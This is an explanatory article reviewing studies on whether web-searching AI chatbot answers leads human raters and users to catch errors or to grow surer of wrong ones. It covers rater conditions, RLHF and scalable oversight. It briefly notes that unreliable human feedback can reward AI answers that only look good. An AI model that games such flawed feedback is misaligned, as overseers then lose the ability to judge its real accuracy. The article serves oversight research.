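# Why checking AI answers on the web can strengthen overseers' errors

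## What is a web check of an AI answer, and why do overseers rely on it?

A web check is a web search someone makes to decide whether a claim is true. It is one of the most common ways to test what an AI system writes. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, and their mistakes read as smoothly as their correct answers. An overseer is anyone who judges whether an AI output is right, for training, evaluation or use. Overseers often do not know the subject they are judging. Some are raters, whom companies pay to label AI outputs one by one. A web check can show an overseer that an answer is wrong, but it can also turn up pages that contain the same mistake, which may make the overseer more confident in the wrong answer.

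Suppose a rater has to mark a chatbot's claim that Asian elephants were the first animals, apart from primates, to recognise themselves in a mirror. The rater doesn't know whether this is true, types "Asian elephants first mirror self-recognition" into a search engine, opens two pages that both call the elephants the first, and marks the answer correct. The answer is wrong, because bottlenose dolphins passed the test in 2001, five years before the elephants. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, put this question to 199 people in an experiment. They trace the confusion to the 2006 elephant study, which became more famous than the dolphin study and which multiple sources describe as the first. Another of their questions could mislead a rater in the same way. Wikipedia's entry on "megadiverse" countries ranks Venezuela above Colombia for biodiversity, but the most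 recent counts of plant species put Colombia ahead.

The imaginary rater made an effort but made two mistakes. First, the rater took the search words from the answer, so the search engine returned pages about elephants. This is an everyday form of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Searching for the question alone might have turned up the dolphins. Second, the rater counted the two pages as independent sources, although both may have taken the error from the same place, in which case the second page adds almost no evidence.

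### Who makes these checks, and what depends on them

Raters check AI answers on the web for a living, and AI companies hire them in large numbers, often through contractors. Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) reported in September that thousands of contractors help improve OpenAI's models, and that some were fired for using AI to do the work. GlobalLogic, one of Google's main contractors, divides its raters into generalists and "super raters" with special knowledge, and most of the early hires were teachers, according to a Guardian report that appears in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

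A former teacher who gets a question about surgery has little to go on except a search, and may not be allowed to skip the question. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* says that in December 2024 Google reportedly told GlobalLogic that raters could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. Raters have also had little time. Google's instructions for Bard, the chatbot that came before Gemini, asked for grades "based on your current knowledge or quick web search" and told raters they did not need to do a rigorous fact check. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that workers sometimes had three minutes for a response. Some had one minute. Raters quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* said they were guessing, and one spoke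 of "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task". These accounts of time pressure come from the early days of Google's chatbot, and the limits may have changed since.

The labels matter most where a company trains on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, raters score or compare answers, the developer trains a second model to predict those scores, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Labelling a wrong answer "correct" pushes the chatbot towards more answers like it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study from Google DeepMind, warn that unreliable feedback risks rewarding behaviour that only looks good. Google has denied that its own quality raters have this influence. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, it said their scores help to measure its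 systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Even if scores are used only for measurement, labelling a wrong answer "correct" makes the model look more accurate than it is.

Such mistakes are common even in a study with no three-minute limit. Jain and colleagues had 475 people judge the factual accuracy of a total of 1,918 individual sentences from Gemini's answers, using online research but no AI assistant. The researchers recruited participants for general competence and did not test their fact-checking skill. On average, the participants agreed with the high-quality reference labels 75.1% of the time.

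Other overseers, such as lawyers and engineers, check AI output because they are answerable for the documents they sign, no matter who drafted them. Human oversight is also covered by law, in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Jain and colleagues argue that such oversight only works if the person adds something that the AI lacks. If the AI alone consistently does better than the AI with a person checking it, there is little reason to keep the person.

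Ordinary users are by far the largest group of overseers. About half of US adults now use AI chatbots, and roughly one in four do so daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Nobody reviews these users' checks, so if a search leads them to accept bad medical or financial advice, they act on it.

### How often people say they check

Survey results differ widely on how often users verify AI answers. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 187 users, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about how they deal with hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements from a language model. Of these users, 38% said they always verify the information they receive, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they don't verify it at all.

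That 38% is hard to reconcile with other figures. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI at least monthly, in a sample built to resemble the adult population. Only 14 said they always verify, 39 said they never do, and the other 947 fell in between. Ryser and colleagues themselves cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. A press release from the marketing agency Clear Spark Digital, *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026), puts the share of US adults who consistently check at 17%, based on a survey of 2,127 people.

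Part of the gap probably comes from who answered and how the researchers asked. Ryser and colleagues found their participants through a university, LinkedIn and e-mail, and their questionnaire included an example of a hallucination, which immediately shook some participants' trust. People in that setting will want to sound careful. Some participants contradicted themselves, saying that they verified everything but also that they trusted AI-written summaries without checking them. Warren and colleagues asked about seven separate steps, from looking things up online to asking a friend, and people may find it harder to answer "always" to a list like that. These numbers support little more than the conclusion that almost everyone checks sometimes and few check every time.

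In the survey by Warren and colleagues, the most common steps for checking a chatbot's answer were looking up more information online, reading the sources the chatbot gave, and seeing what other people on the internet had said. Comparing several chatbots was among the least common. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) asked 153 frequent users, mostly students and mostly in technical subjects, what they always verify. Factual content was named by 68.0%, numbers by 51.6%, and creative ideas by 36.6%. Two thirds of the group agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it.

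Yazan and colleagues recorded people's behaviour, which is better evidence than self-description. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer on the screen, right for three questions and wrong for three, while a browser extension logged the pages they visited. Of the 199 people, 82 looked at ordinary, non-AI web pages for every question and 63 for none. Checking depended on the person, and whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open an outside page. Pyae found no link between trust and checking (a correlation of .01), but relied on single survey questions, so the log deserves more weight. However, many people dropped out of Yazan and colleagues' study when they learned that they had to install the extension, which weakens its evidence.

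Visiting more web pages was not associated with more correct answers in this experiment. Yazan and colleagues attribute this to people seeing the chatbot's answer first and then treating one source that agreed with it as enough confirmation. The result applies to hard cases, though. The researchers chose the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search was likely to find support for it.

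### The four outcomes of a check

An AI answer is either right or wrong, and the overseer either accepts or rejects it. This gives four outcomes, two of them errors. Rejecting a right answer is under-reliance. Accepting a wrong one is over-reliance. (Jain and colleagues use a stricter test for over-reliance: raters must do worse on the AI's mistakes with its help than they would have done alone. Their test leaves out people who would have made the same mistake anyway.)

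A single accuracy figure combines the two kinds of error, so it can hide the one that matters. In the invented example below, an overseer judges 1,000 answers, 800 right and 200 wrong, once from reading alone and once after a web check.

| Outcome | Reading alone | After a web check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right answer kept | 640 | 720 |
| Right answer rejected (under-reliance) | 160 | 80 |
| Wrong answer caught | 120 | 90 |
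| Wrong answer kept (over-reliance) | 80 | 110 |
| Correct judgments in total | 760 (76%) | 810 (81%) |

Accuracy goes up by five points, but the overseer also approves 30 more wrong answers. After searching, the overseer accepts many right answers they had doubted, and because right answers are four times as common as wrong ones, this gain outweighs the added errors. The approved answers are still slightly less reliable as a group: 80 of 720 were wrong before the check (11%) and 110 of 830 after it (13%). This higher error rate is a disadvantage for anyone who trains a model on the approved answers or acts on them.

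The arithmetic is simple. Let *p* be the share of AI answers that are right, *a* the rate at which the overseer accepts right answers and *b* the rate for wrong ones. Then

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*).

A check that raises both *a* and *b* improves accuracy whenever *p* times the rise in *a* is larger than (1 − *p*) times the rise in *b*. With *p* at 80%, as in the table, accuracy still improves if *b* rises almost four times as much as *a*. With *p* at 95%, *b* can rise almost nineteen times as much. So the better the AI, the less overseers' accuracy shows whether they are catching its mistakes.

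Discernment is the ability to accept true claims and reject false ones, as opposed to believing more or less of everything. A simple measure of it is *a* minus *b*. In the table, *a* rises from 80% to 90% and *b* from 40% to 55%, so discernment falls from 40 points to 35 even though accuracy rises. Accuracy improved because the overseer became readier to accept answers. An overseer who accepted all 1,000 answers without reading them would be 80% accurate, better than the careful reader in the first column, but would catch no wrong answers. Searching can also make a person more suspicious of everything, so that they catch more wrong answers but reject more right ones, with no gain in discernment.

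This bears on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise more capable ones. (Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can also refer to coping with a large volume of outputs.) In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the usual set-up as a trusted but weaker judge facing a powerful model that is not yet trusted. The judge knows less than the model and knows that the model is usually right, so deferring to it is a sensible default. Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to test whether a method of oversight does better than deference. A web check looks like an obvious way to do better, because it brings in information from outside the model.

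### What it means to entrench an error

The table also leaves out how sure the overseer is. A check entrenches an error when the overseer still accepts the wrong answer afterwards and is more confident in it. Suppose the rater in the elephant case was 60% sure after reading the chatbot's answer and 90% sure after reading the two web pages. The label is "correct" both times, so a count of labels would miss the change. But a rater who is 60% sure might flag the item, or defer to a second rater who said dolphins, and a rater who is 90% sure is much less likely to do either.

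Becoming more confident in an answer after a search is often reasonable, because for most questions the pages that agree with a right answer are also right. But the overseer cannot easily tell when this no longer holds, as in a data void, a search query for which little or no reliable material exists. To measure how searching affects confidence, Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers how confident they were in an AI's answers before and after they researched each question online for about twenty minutes. Their confidence rose during the research, including on the questions where the AI was wrong.

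## Does searching the web make people believe false news?

Much of the best evidence on searching and belief comes from experiments that researchers ran with news articles before chatbots became popular. The task is similar to a rater's. In both, someone reads a claim on a subject they may know little about, searches the web, and decides whether the claim is true. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five such experiments, run in the United States between November 2019 and November 2021. The search effect is the change in how often people rate a claim as true when they are told to search first. For false articles it was positive in all five experiments, meaning that searching made people more likely to believe them.

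### How the experiments worked

To test widely read articles without picking them by hand, the team used an automatic procedure. Each day it selected the most popular article of the past 24 hours from each of five groups of websites. Two groups were mainstream (one liberal, one conservative) and three were low-quality (one liberal, one conservative, one without clear politics). In most experiments, respondents saw the articles within two or three days of publication.

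Fact-checking organisations rarely publish a verdict that quickly, so Aslett and colleagues hired six professional fact-checkers from leading national outlets, at ten dollars an article, to rate each article as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. The most common verdict became the article's label. Most articles received five verdicts.

Respondents chose between the same three options for the article's central claim, and then rated it on a seven-point scale. People in the search group first read instructions to find evidence from another source, using a keyword search on a search engine or a site they trusted. They were to look for the best evidence they could find or, if they found nothing they trusted, take the most relevant evidence "from any source, even one you don't trust". They also had to report their search words and paste a link to their best evidence. The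 line about untrusted sources may have led some people to bad pages, but an additional experiment with other wordings produced similar effects.

| Study | Dates | Comparison | People judging false articles | Rise in "true" ratings of false articles |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Nov 2019 – Jan 2020 | Searchers against non-searchers | 1,748 | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Nov 2019 – Feb 2020 | Same people before and after searching | 1,010 | 7.1 points |
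| 3 | Mar – Apr 2020 | As study 2, with articles 3 to 5 months old | 982 | 6.6 points |
| 4 | May – June 2020 | As study 2, with COVID-19 articles | 386 | 6.7 points |
| 5 | July – Nov 2021 | Searchers against non-searchers, with browser logs | 1,072 | 10.7 points |

Study 1 randomly assigned some participants to search the web. Searching raised the share of false articles rated as true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%. This implies that non-searchers rated false articles as true about 30% of the time and searchers about 36%. Most people in both groups didn't believe the articles. Ratings on the seven-point scale moved in the same direction, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

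In Study 2, each person judged an article, searched the web, then judged the article again. This was a harder test in one respect, because searching could only have an effect by changing an answer the person had already given. Among people who had first rated a false article correctly, 17.6% switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it switched to "false or misleading". People who couldn't decide at first also moved towards "true" more often than towards "false".

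Study 2 had no group that judged the article twice without searching, so part of the shift could have come from judging it again. Some people would have changed their answer on a second look anyway, and repeating a claim is known to make it more believable. Studies 1 and 5 don't have this problem because they compared separate groups.

Studies 3 and 4 tested two reasons the effect might go away. Study 3 tested whether it would fade with time, since fact-checks and better reporting might have appeared a few months after publication. Three to five months later, the team showed the articles from study 2 to new people and got almost the same result. Study 4 used articles about COVID-19, which reliable outlets covered heavily, so a search ought to turn up good pages. Searching still increased belief in false articles about the pandemic as much as it had for the other false articles.

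For study 5, the team recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Of the participants in all the studies, these workers were the most like professional raters. They had to search with Google and install a browser extension that recorded the top ten results. The effect was the largest of any study, at 10.7 points. Aslett and colleagues suspect this was because they could verify who had searched and paid in full only those who did. In the earlier studies, some people in the search group may not have searched, which would have reduced the measured effect.

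### What the searches returned

Aslett and colleagues judged the quality of the search results using scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100 on credibility and transparency. Sites that score below 60 count as unreliable. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site in their results, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one.

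Searches for a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. Part of this gap exists because searching for a headline tends to bring up the article itself. But when the team left the original article out of the results, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

The headline of one false article began "U.S. faces engineered famine". Of the searches for "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" in front of it. Reliable outlets are unlikely to use that phrase, so it mostly brings up pages that share the article's view of events. Aslett and colleagues see this as an example of a data void. A rater who copies a distinctive phrase from a chatbot's answer into a search engine could run into the same problem.

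Copied headlines can't explain most of the bad results, though. They made up only about 9% of all searches. If 77% of those and 21% of the rest returned an unreliable site, copied headlines account for about 27% of the searches that returned one. People with weaker digital skills were somewhat more likely to paste in the headline or address, but someone who never did so could still easily get an unreliable page.

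Searchers believed false articles clearly more often than non-searchers did when at least a tenth of their search results came from unreliable sites. Even when all of the top ten results came from sites scoring above 85, searchers believed false articles about as often as non-searchers did.

This link doesn't prove that bad results caused the false beliefs. People were randomly assigned to search or not, but the searchers chose their own search terms, which affected the results they saw. Someone who pastes a headline into Google may be a less careful reader than average and might have believed the article without searching. Comparing such people with the whole control group mixes the effect of the search results with the effect of differences between readers. Aslett and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result only as consistent with their explanation. To settle the question, researchers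 would have to randomly assign people good or bad results.

Related work on health suggests that the content of search results matters. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 study by Pogacar and colleagues on medical treatments, in which search results that leaned towards wrong information made people less likely to answer correctly, and results that leaned towards correct information made them more likely to. This makes it more plausible that bad pages contribute to belief in false news, but it doesn't show how much of the effect of searching they explain.

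Elsweiler and colleagues also reanalyzed the search logs from study 5, which contain 765 queries about false articles. People who rejected the article had made more queries on average (1.82 against 1.53), and their results came from sites with higher NewsGuard scores (87.3 against 82.9). Those who believed it had kept their queries closer to the headline's wording throughout the session. Later queries also tended to return somewhat better sites.

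They conclude that the trouble lies in how people search rather than in searching itself. The logs can't fully support that, because they cover only people who searched and can't show how the same people would have judged without searching. Careful readers may also both make more queries and be harder to fool. The logs are a good reason to test better search habits, but not yet evidence that better habits would remove the effect.

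### Searching also raised belief in true news

The results for false articles alone can't show whether searching makes people believe more of everything. Aslett and colleagues ran the same comparisons for true articles, and belief in those rose too, by 15 points in study 5 but only 2.1 points in study 2. The increases in studies 2 and 4 were small enough to be due to chance.

By the same arithmetic as in the previous section, whether searching improves accuracy overall depends on how many of the claims are false. Let *q* be the share of false items among those a person searches for, *F* the rise in "true" ratings for false items, and *T* the rise for true items. The change in accuracy is then

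(1 − *q*) × *T* − *q* × *F*,

which is zero when *q* = *T* / (*T* + *F*). Above that share, searching lowers accuracy. This counts a false item as handled correctly whenever the person does not rate it true, so "could not determine" is a success. With study 5's figures the break-even share is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.107), or about 58%. With study 2's it is 0.021 / (0.021 + 0.071), or about 23%.

| Study | Rise for false articles | Rise for true articles | Change in discernment | Break-even share of false items |
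|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.7 | 7.2 | +1.5 | 56% |
| 2 | 7.1 | 2.1 | −5.0 | 23% |
| 3 | 6.6 | 4.7 | −1.9 | 42% |
| 4 | 6.7 | 3.0 | −3.7 | 31% |
| 5 | 10.7 | 15.0 | +4.3 | 58% |

Discernment fell in the three studies where people judged the same article twice, which is closer to what an overseer does when they form an opinion and then look it up. It rose a little in the two studies that compared separate groups, which are closer to a rater who searches before giving any verdict. Whether people search before or after forming an opinion may therefore matter, but the two kinds of study also differed in other ways, and these figures are rough. Given the statistical uncertainty in study 5's effect on false articles alone, the break-even share could be anywhere from about 44% to 88%.

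In the previous section's invented example, 200 of the 1,000 AI answers are wrong. At that rate, looking up every answer would raise the overseer's accuracy with the figures from any of the five studies. With study 5's figures, the overseer would accept 120 more right answers and 21 more wrong ones. With study 2's, the overseer would accept 17 more right answers and 14 more wrong ones, a net gain of only 3 correct judgments from 1,000 searches. But many overseers don't look up every answer. If they look up only the ones that seem doubtful, the share of false answers among those will be higher, and could well be above the break-even point even when the AI is usually right.

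The effect on true articles also varied by publisher. Belief in true articles from mainstream sites rose little or not at all in most of the studies, and fell slightly in study 2. Between 65% and 80% of the control group already believed these articles, which left less room for a rise. Belief in true articles from low-quality sites rose by 8 to 23 points, and in all five studies it rose more than belief in false articles did.

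That comparison is more favorable to searching than the headline result. When a true article comes from an unknown or disreputable site, readers can't rely on the publisher's name, so finding the same story elsewhere is useful. If most of the false articles came from similar sites, as seems likely, then searching helped people tell true from false among articles from such sites, even though it also led them to believe more false ones. Aslett and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory, so it needs a proper test.

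A companion paper, *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), compared searching with two other kinds of extra information. Reading the full article instead of only the headline and opening lines helped people reach the fact-checkers' verdict, and so did seeing who had published it. Searching improved their judgments of true articles but worsened their judgments of false ones, as in the main study. The same team did both studies with much the same method, so the companion paper is not an independent replication.

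The main evidence in favour of searching comes from people doing almost the same job as a rater. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021), liberal and conservative crowdworkers judged 374 news-like articles, with or without doing research. Searching first made their ratings better and less partisan. According to the University of Michigan's *Reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers' misinformation judgments, reduces partisan bias* (2023), a panel of 16 or more workers who had searched did better than a panel of three journalists. Resnick advised using crowdworkers in place of journalists "only if you ask the crowdworkers to do some searching" first.

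This result and that of Aslett and colleagues can both be right, although they look like opposites. Resnick and colleagues report better ratings across their articles as a whole, while the best-known result of Aslett and colleagues covers only the false ones. In studies 1 and 5, which also compared separate groups, searching raised belief in true articles more than belief in false ones, which would improve ratings overall as long as not too many of the articles were false. A large panel also cancels out mistakes that only a few of its members make, but not a mistake that most of them pick up from the same search results.

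### Doubts about the verdicts and the data

All of these results depend on the fact-checkers' verdicts, and the fact-checkers often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Aslett and colleagues call this quite low, though slightly better than in earlier work that used professional fact-checkers similarly. With five verdicts, an article could count as false even if two fact-checkers had called it true. A respondent who rated that article true after searching would count as misinformed despite agreeing with those two.

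To deal with this, the team repeated the analysis with only the articles whose label would have stayed the same if any one fact-checker had changed their mind. The effect still pointed in the same direction, but it was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they tested this way for the three-way verdict, and in one of the four for the rating scale. The effect also grew weaker as the fact-checkers agreed more. Some loss of significance is expected with fewer articles, but the weakening suggests that searching misleads people more about disputed claims than about plain falsehoods.

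Part of the effect may also come from the label "false or misleading". An article can mislead by leaving things out even when each fact in it is correct. When Elsweiler and colleagues collected their own false articles, many of the writers avoided explicit claims and built a misleading story from carefully chosen quotations. Someone who searches for such a quotation will find that it is real, and may rate the article as true. An overseer can make the same mistake with an AI summary in which each sentence is accurate but the overall picture is wrong.

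People also dropped out of the search and control groups at different rates. In study 5, 62% of the search group left before the end, compared with 20% of the control group. The team attributes this to the browser extension, which switched off unless people waited at least five seconds on each page of Google results. Those who stayed were similar in both groups in age, education and other such characteristics, but they may have differed in patience or in how readily they trust what they read, which the team could not compare as easily. The gap was much smaller in study 1, where 58% of the search group and 51% of the control group dropped out after the consent questions. Study 1's effect was also smaller than study 5's, and only just statistically significant.

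The experiments also told people to search, which is different from letting them decide. In the control groups, people who chose to search were also more likely to believe false articles. That agrees with the main result, but these people may already have differed from those who didn't search.

The searches are now five to seven years old, and both search engines and the web have changed since. Aslett and colleagues expected this, and point out that Google had begun to warn users when it had no credible results for a query. Elsweiler and colleagues had a language model write queries about the 17 false articles from study 5, more than two years after publication, and ran them on Bing. The results averaged about 94 to 95 on NewsGuard's scale, well above the scores in the original logs. Elsweiler and colleagues suggest that publishers had taken down many of the false articles and that search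 engines had pushed others down the rankings. Because the search engine and the author of the queries also differed, the comparison is only weak evidence that results improved over time. We can also infer little from it about new claims, because publishers and search engines have not yet had time to remove or demote false articles about them.

Elsweiler and colleagues tested new claims by giving each of 200 people one of four false articles and having them search through a Bing-based system. After searching, 59.2% correctly identified the article as false, 31.3% believed it and the rest couldn't tell. This was slightly better than in study 5, but the researchers had deliberately picked articles with clear claims, which probably made the task easier. Some participants saw a search tip, such as to use their own words or to read all the results first, but the tips had no significant effect on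 the quality of the results. Because everyone searched, the experiment can't show whether searching helped or hurt. The evidence that searching raises belief in false news still comes mostly from Aslett and colleagues.

### Experiments in which searching corrected people

*Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* (Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki, 2021) found that searching reduced belief in one false claim in Japan. The claim was a widespread rumour that more than 20% of people on welfare are Zainichi Koreans, a long-established Korean minority. Government figures put the share at about 1.7%. In the first experiment, in 2015, one group looked up whether the rumour was true, while a control group looked up an unrelated claim about online shopping. Afterwards, 25.6% of those who had looked up the rumour believed it, compared with 37.9% of the control group.

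Searching reduced belief in the rumour most among the people most inclined to believe it. Among those with cold feelings towards South Korea, belief was 50% in the control group and 26% in the search group. Among those with warmer feelings, searching made no detectable difference. The researchers had expected the opposite pattern, which is also what confirmation bias would predict.

They repeated the experiment in 2017 with 2,189 people and varied the instructions. Belief fell by 6.9 points with the original instruction, by 10 points when they asked people to look for objectively accurate information, and by 14.7 points when they asked for information that was as agreeable as possible. Most participants said a neutral, factual page had been the most informative. In both experiments, however, people who had looked up the rumour felt slightly colder towards the minority afterwards, probably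 because they had read so many hostile pages.

The other favourable result concerns vaccines. In Zürich in November 2021, Kessler and Humprecht (2023), in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, showed about 105 people a misleading German-language video about COVID-19 vaccination. They then searched the web for as long as they liked while an eye tracker recorded what they read. Afterwards, their credibility ratings on a five-point scale fell from 2.2 to 1.9 for the video's content and from 2.3 to 1.9 for its speaker. Only about 8% of the pages they read contained completely false claims, and a similar share contained half-truths. Many of their searches about vaccination were negative in tone, focusing on deaths or side effects, but the pages they read were mostly neutral.

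This is weaker evidence than the Japanese experiments. Everyone searched, so their trust in the video might have fallen over time even without a search. The participants were also sceptical before they searched. Of the 105, 91 were already vaccinated, and they rated the video's credibility as low. Neither team tested true claims, so we can't tell whether people got better at telling true claims from false ones or became more doubtful of everything.

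The most obvious difference from the American experiments is what people could find by searching. The Japanese rumour was old and contained a number, and the government had published the correct one. For fresh articles from obscure sites, such an answer often hasn't been published. The topic alone doesn't determine the effect of searching, since it made false COVID-19 articles more credible in study 4 but made the COVID-19 videos less credible in Zürich. A search about vaccination in general can lead to health authorities and encyclopedias, but a search about one claim in a three-day-old article may lead mainly to copies of that claim.

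Search effort also differed. Kobayashi and colleagues made people in the first experiment search for at least five minutes before answering. In Zürich, the average search lasted 17 minutes and took about six queries, compared with fewer than two in the logs from study 5. The Zürich queries were also shorter, averaging 3.4 words against more than six, which leaves less room for phrases taken from the source. These differences fit the idea that longer searches in one's own words work better, but none of these studies varied effort while keeping the claim the same. The countries, languages and search topics also differed, so how much each factor contributed is unclear.

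The type of claim may be an overseer's most useful guide to how far to trust a search. Checking a population figure in an AI answer against official statistics is much like the Japanese experiments, while checking an AI summary of a disputed event from yesterday is more like the American ones. A quick search deserves much less trust in the second case.

People do change their minds when the evidence is clear and correct. Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025), in *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, asked 662 Americans to judge 18 news items. Some could press a button up to nine times to see a correct "True" or "False" verdict based on the fact-checking site Snopes. Among people on the same fixed pay, accuracy was 53.6% without the button and 72.1% with it. Those with the button used it for about 40% of the items. Their accuracy was about what it would have been if they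 had believed every verdict they saw and done no better than the others on the remaining 60%.

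## Do people become surer of wrong AI answers after searching?

In Study 2 by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers became surer of an AI's answers, including the wrong ones, as they researched them. This is the most direct evidence on the question. An overseer who looks up a chatbot's answer has to interpret web pages with that answer already in mind, rather than getting a reliable "True" or "False" from a fact-checking site.

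### How Study 2 worked

The 106 participants were English speakers in the UK who had done well on a short version of the task. Most had a university degree, but few had worked in medicine or law. Over several weeks, each answered the same 48 questions, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Every question had two possible answers.

One question was which of two Lojban sentences, differing in a single word, better translated a sentence about crying at a funeral. The AI's answer was the one with *klaku*, with the explanation that *klaku* means "cry" while *krixa* means "scream". Anyone can check that in an online Lojban dictionary. The law and surgery questions were harder to check. Recchia and colleagues had reworded them and made sure Google didn't return the originals, so participants had to find the relevant rule or medical fact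 and apply it themselves.

The AI was gpt-4-0613, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and its answers included step-by-step reasoning. It answered 36 questions correctly and 12 incorrectly. Participants knew only that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

For each question, participants moved a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They did this before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research, during which they recorded their screens and could not use chatbots. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also received guidelines consisting of six questions they could research to check the answer. The AI that gave the answer also wrote these questions.

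### Accuracy and confidence

People without the guidelines were right 74% of the time and people with them 73%, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants did about 16 hours of research each, at 20 minutes a question, but accepting every AI answer without any research would have given a score of 75%.

Their confidence in the right answers did grow, though. In the group without guidelines, it rose from about 53% at the start to 63% after reading the AI's answer and 79% after the research (converted from averages on a logarithmic scale). But it would also have risen if people had moved closer to the AI's answer on every question, because three quarters of its answers were right. To tell whether they were learning to separate right answers from wrong ones, we need to look separately at the questions the AI got right and the ones it got wrong.

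Recchia and colleagues show confidence in the wrong answers in graphs, without printing the values, but their other results allow an estimate. They measured confidence in log odds, ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)), where *c* is the probability a person gives to an answer. A probability of 50% is 0 on this scale, 75% is about 1.1 and 90% is about 2.2. Let *R* be the average rise in log odds for the AI's answer, from the first slider reading to the last, when the AI was right, and *W* the same rise when it was wrong. With two options, moving towards a wrong answer means moving away from the right one by the same amount. The average rise for the right answers is therefore

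0.75 × *R* − 0.25 × *W*.

This came to 1.17 without the guidelines and 1.00 with them. In a separate analysis, the gap between *R* and *W* was 0.72 without the guidelines and 0.50 with them. Solving for *R* and *W* gives the figures below. The percentages show what the final confidence of someone who started at 50% would be.

| Group | AI right: rise in log odds | AI wrong: rise in log odds |
|---|---:|---:|
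| Without guidelines | 1.98 (50% to 88%) | 1.26 (50% to 78%) |
| With guidelines | 1.75 (50% to 85%) | 1.25 (50% to 78%) |

The figures are approximate, partly because the separate analysis left out nine people, but they are consistent with Recchia and colleagues' finding that both groups moved equally far towards the AI's wrong answers. They cover both reading the answer and researching it, and the graphs show confidence in the wrong answers rising again during the research.

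People could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since they moved further towards the right ones. But an overseer who is 88% sure of right answers and 78% sure of wrong ones will pass most of both. If a company sent answers to a second rater only when the first was less than 70% sure of them, the second rater would never see many of the AI's errors.

People became surer of wrong answers even when they were offered extra money for correct ones. Recchia and colleagues ran the study in two waves, of 67 and 39 people, and in the second wave they offered $15 for each correct answer on top of the basic $17.50 per question. The guidelines were associated with slightly lower accuracy in the first wave (72% against 74%) but not in the second (75% against 74%). The bonus may not explain this difference, because the team also changed the instructions between waves.

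### Why their confidence rose

Participants wrote short explanations of their reasoning, and in the published version of the study, Recchia and colleagues quote several from people who had become surer of a wrong answer. A common reason was that they had found nothing against it. One person researched all the AI's suggested questions, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI must be right. Another had struggled to understand a legal question and "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

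Finding no contradiction is good evidence for an AI's answer only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. A layperson with 20 minutes to research a question about surgery may well miss contradicting evidence. The person who struggled with the legal question had even less reason to become surer. If the research taught them nothing, their confidence should have stayed the same as it was right after they read the AI's answer.

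Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, even if it didn't bear on the final answer. This is easy with a long answer. A wrong answer about a contract might state the legal rule correctly and then misapply it. A search would confirm the rule, and the reader might take that as support for the conclusion. The first wave's instructions may have made this more likely, because people who felt they had finished early had to spend the rest of their 20 minutes checking specific claims in the AI's answer.

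The guidelines were meant to direct people to the weak points, but many didn't. For the 12 questions the AI got wrong, experts judged only 39% of the suggested research questions likely to help a non-expert find the right answer. Even among those the model had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. People who worked through the whole list could easily spend their time confirming things that were true but irrelevant.

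Recchia and colleagues call the result confirmation bias. That is plausible, and the written explanations support it, but the experiment can't rule out other causes because everyone in the main study saw the AI's answer before searching. Some of the 12 questions that misled GPT-4 may mislead anyone who looks them up, even without seeing an AI answer. Twelve questions is also a small sample, and the questions differed from each other much more than the people did, so the rise in confidence could have been noticeably larger or smaller with a different dozen wrong answers.

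Ten additional people researched the same 48 questions without any AI answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the 106 people in the main study, but their scores varied much more. Two of them got 43 and 42 questions right, better than anyone in the main study, while two others got only 24 and 28. The person who got 43 right made five mistakes, so they were right on at least seven of the 12 questions that the AI got wrong. This suggests that the web contained enough to expose many of the AI's errors, unless this person already knew the subjects well.

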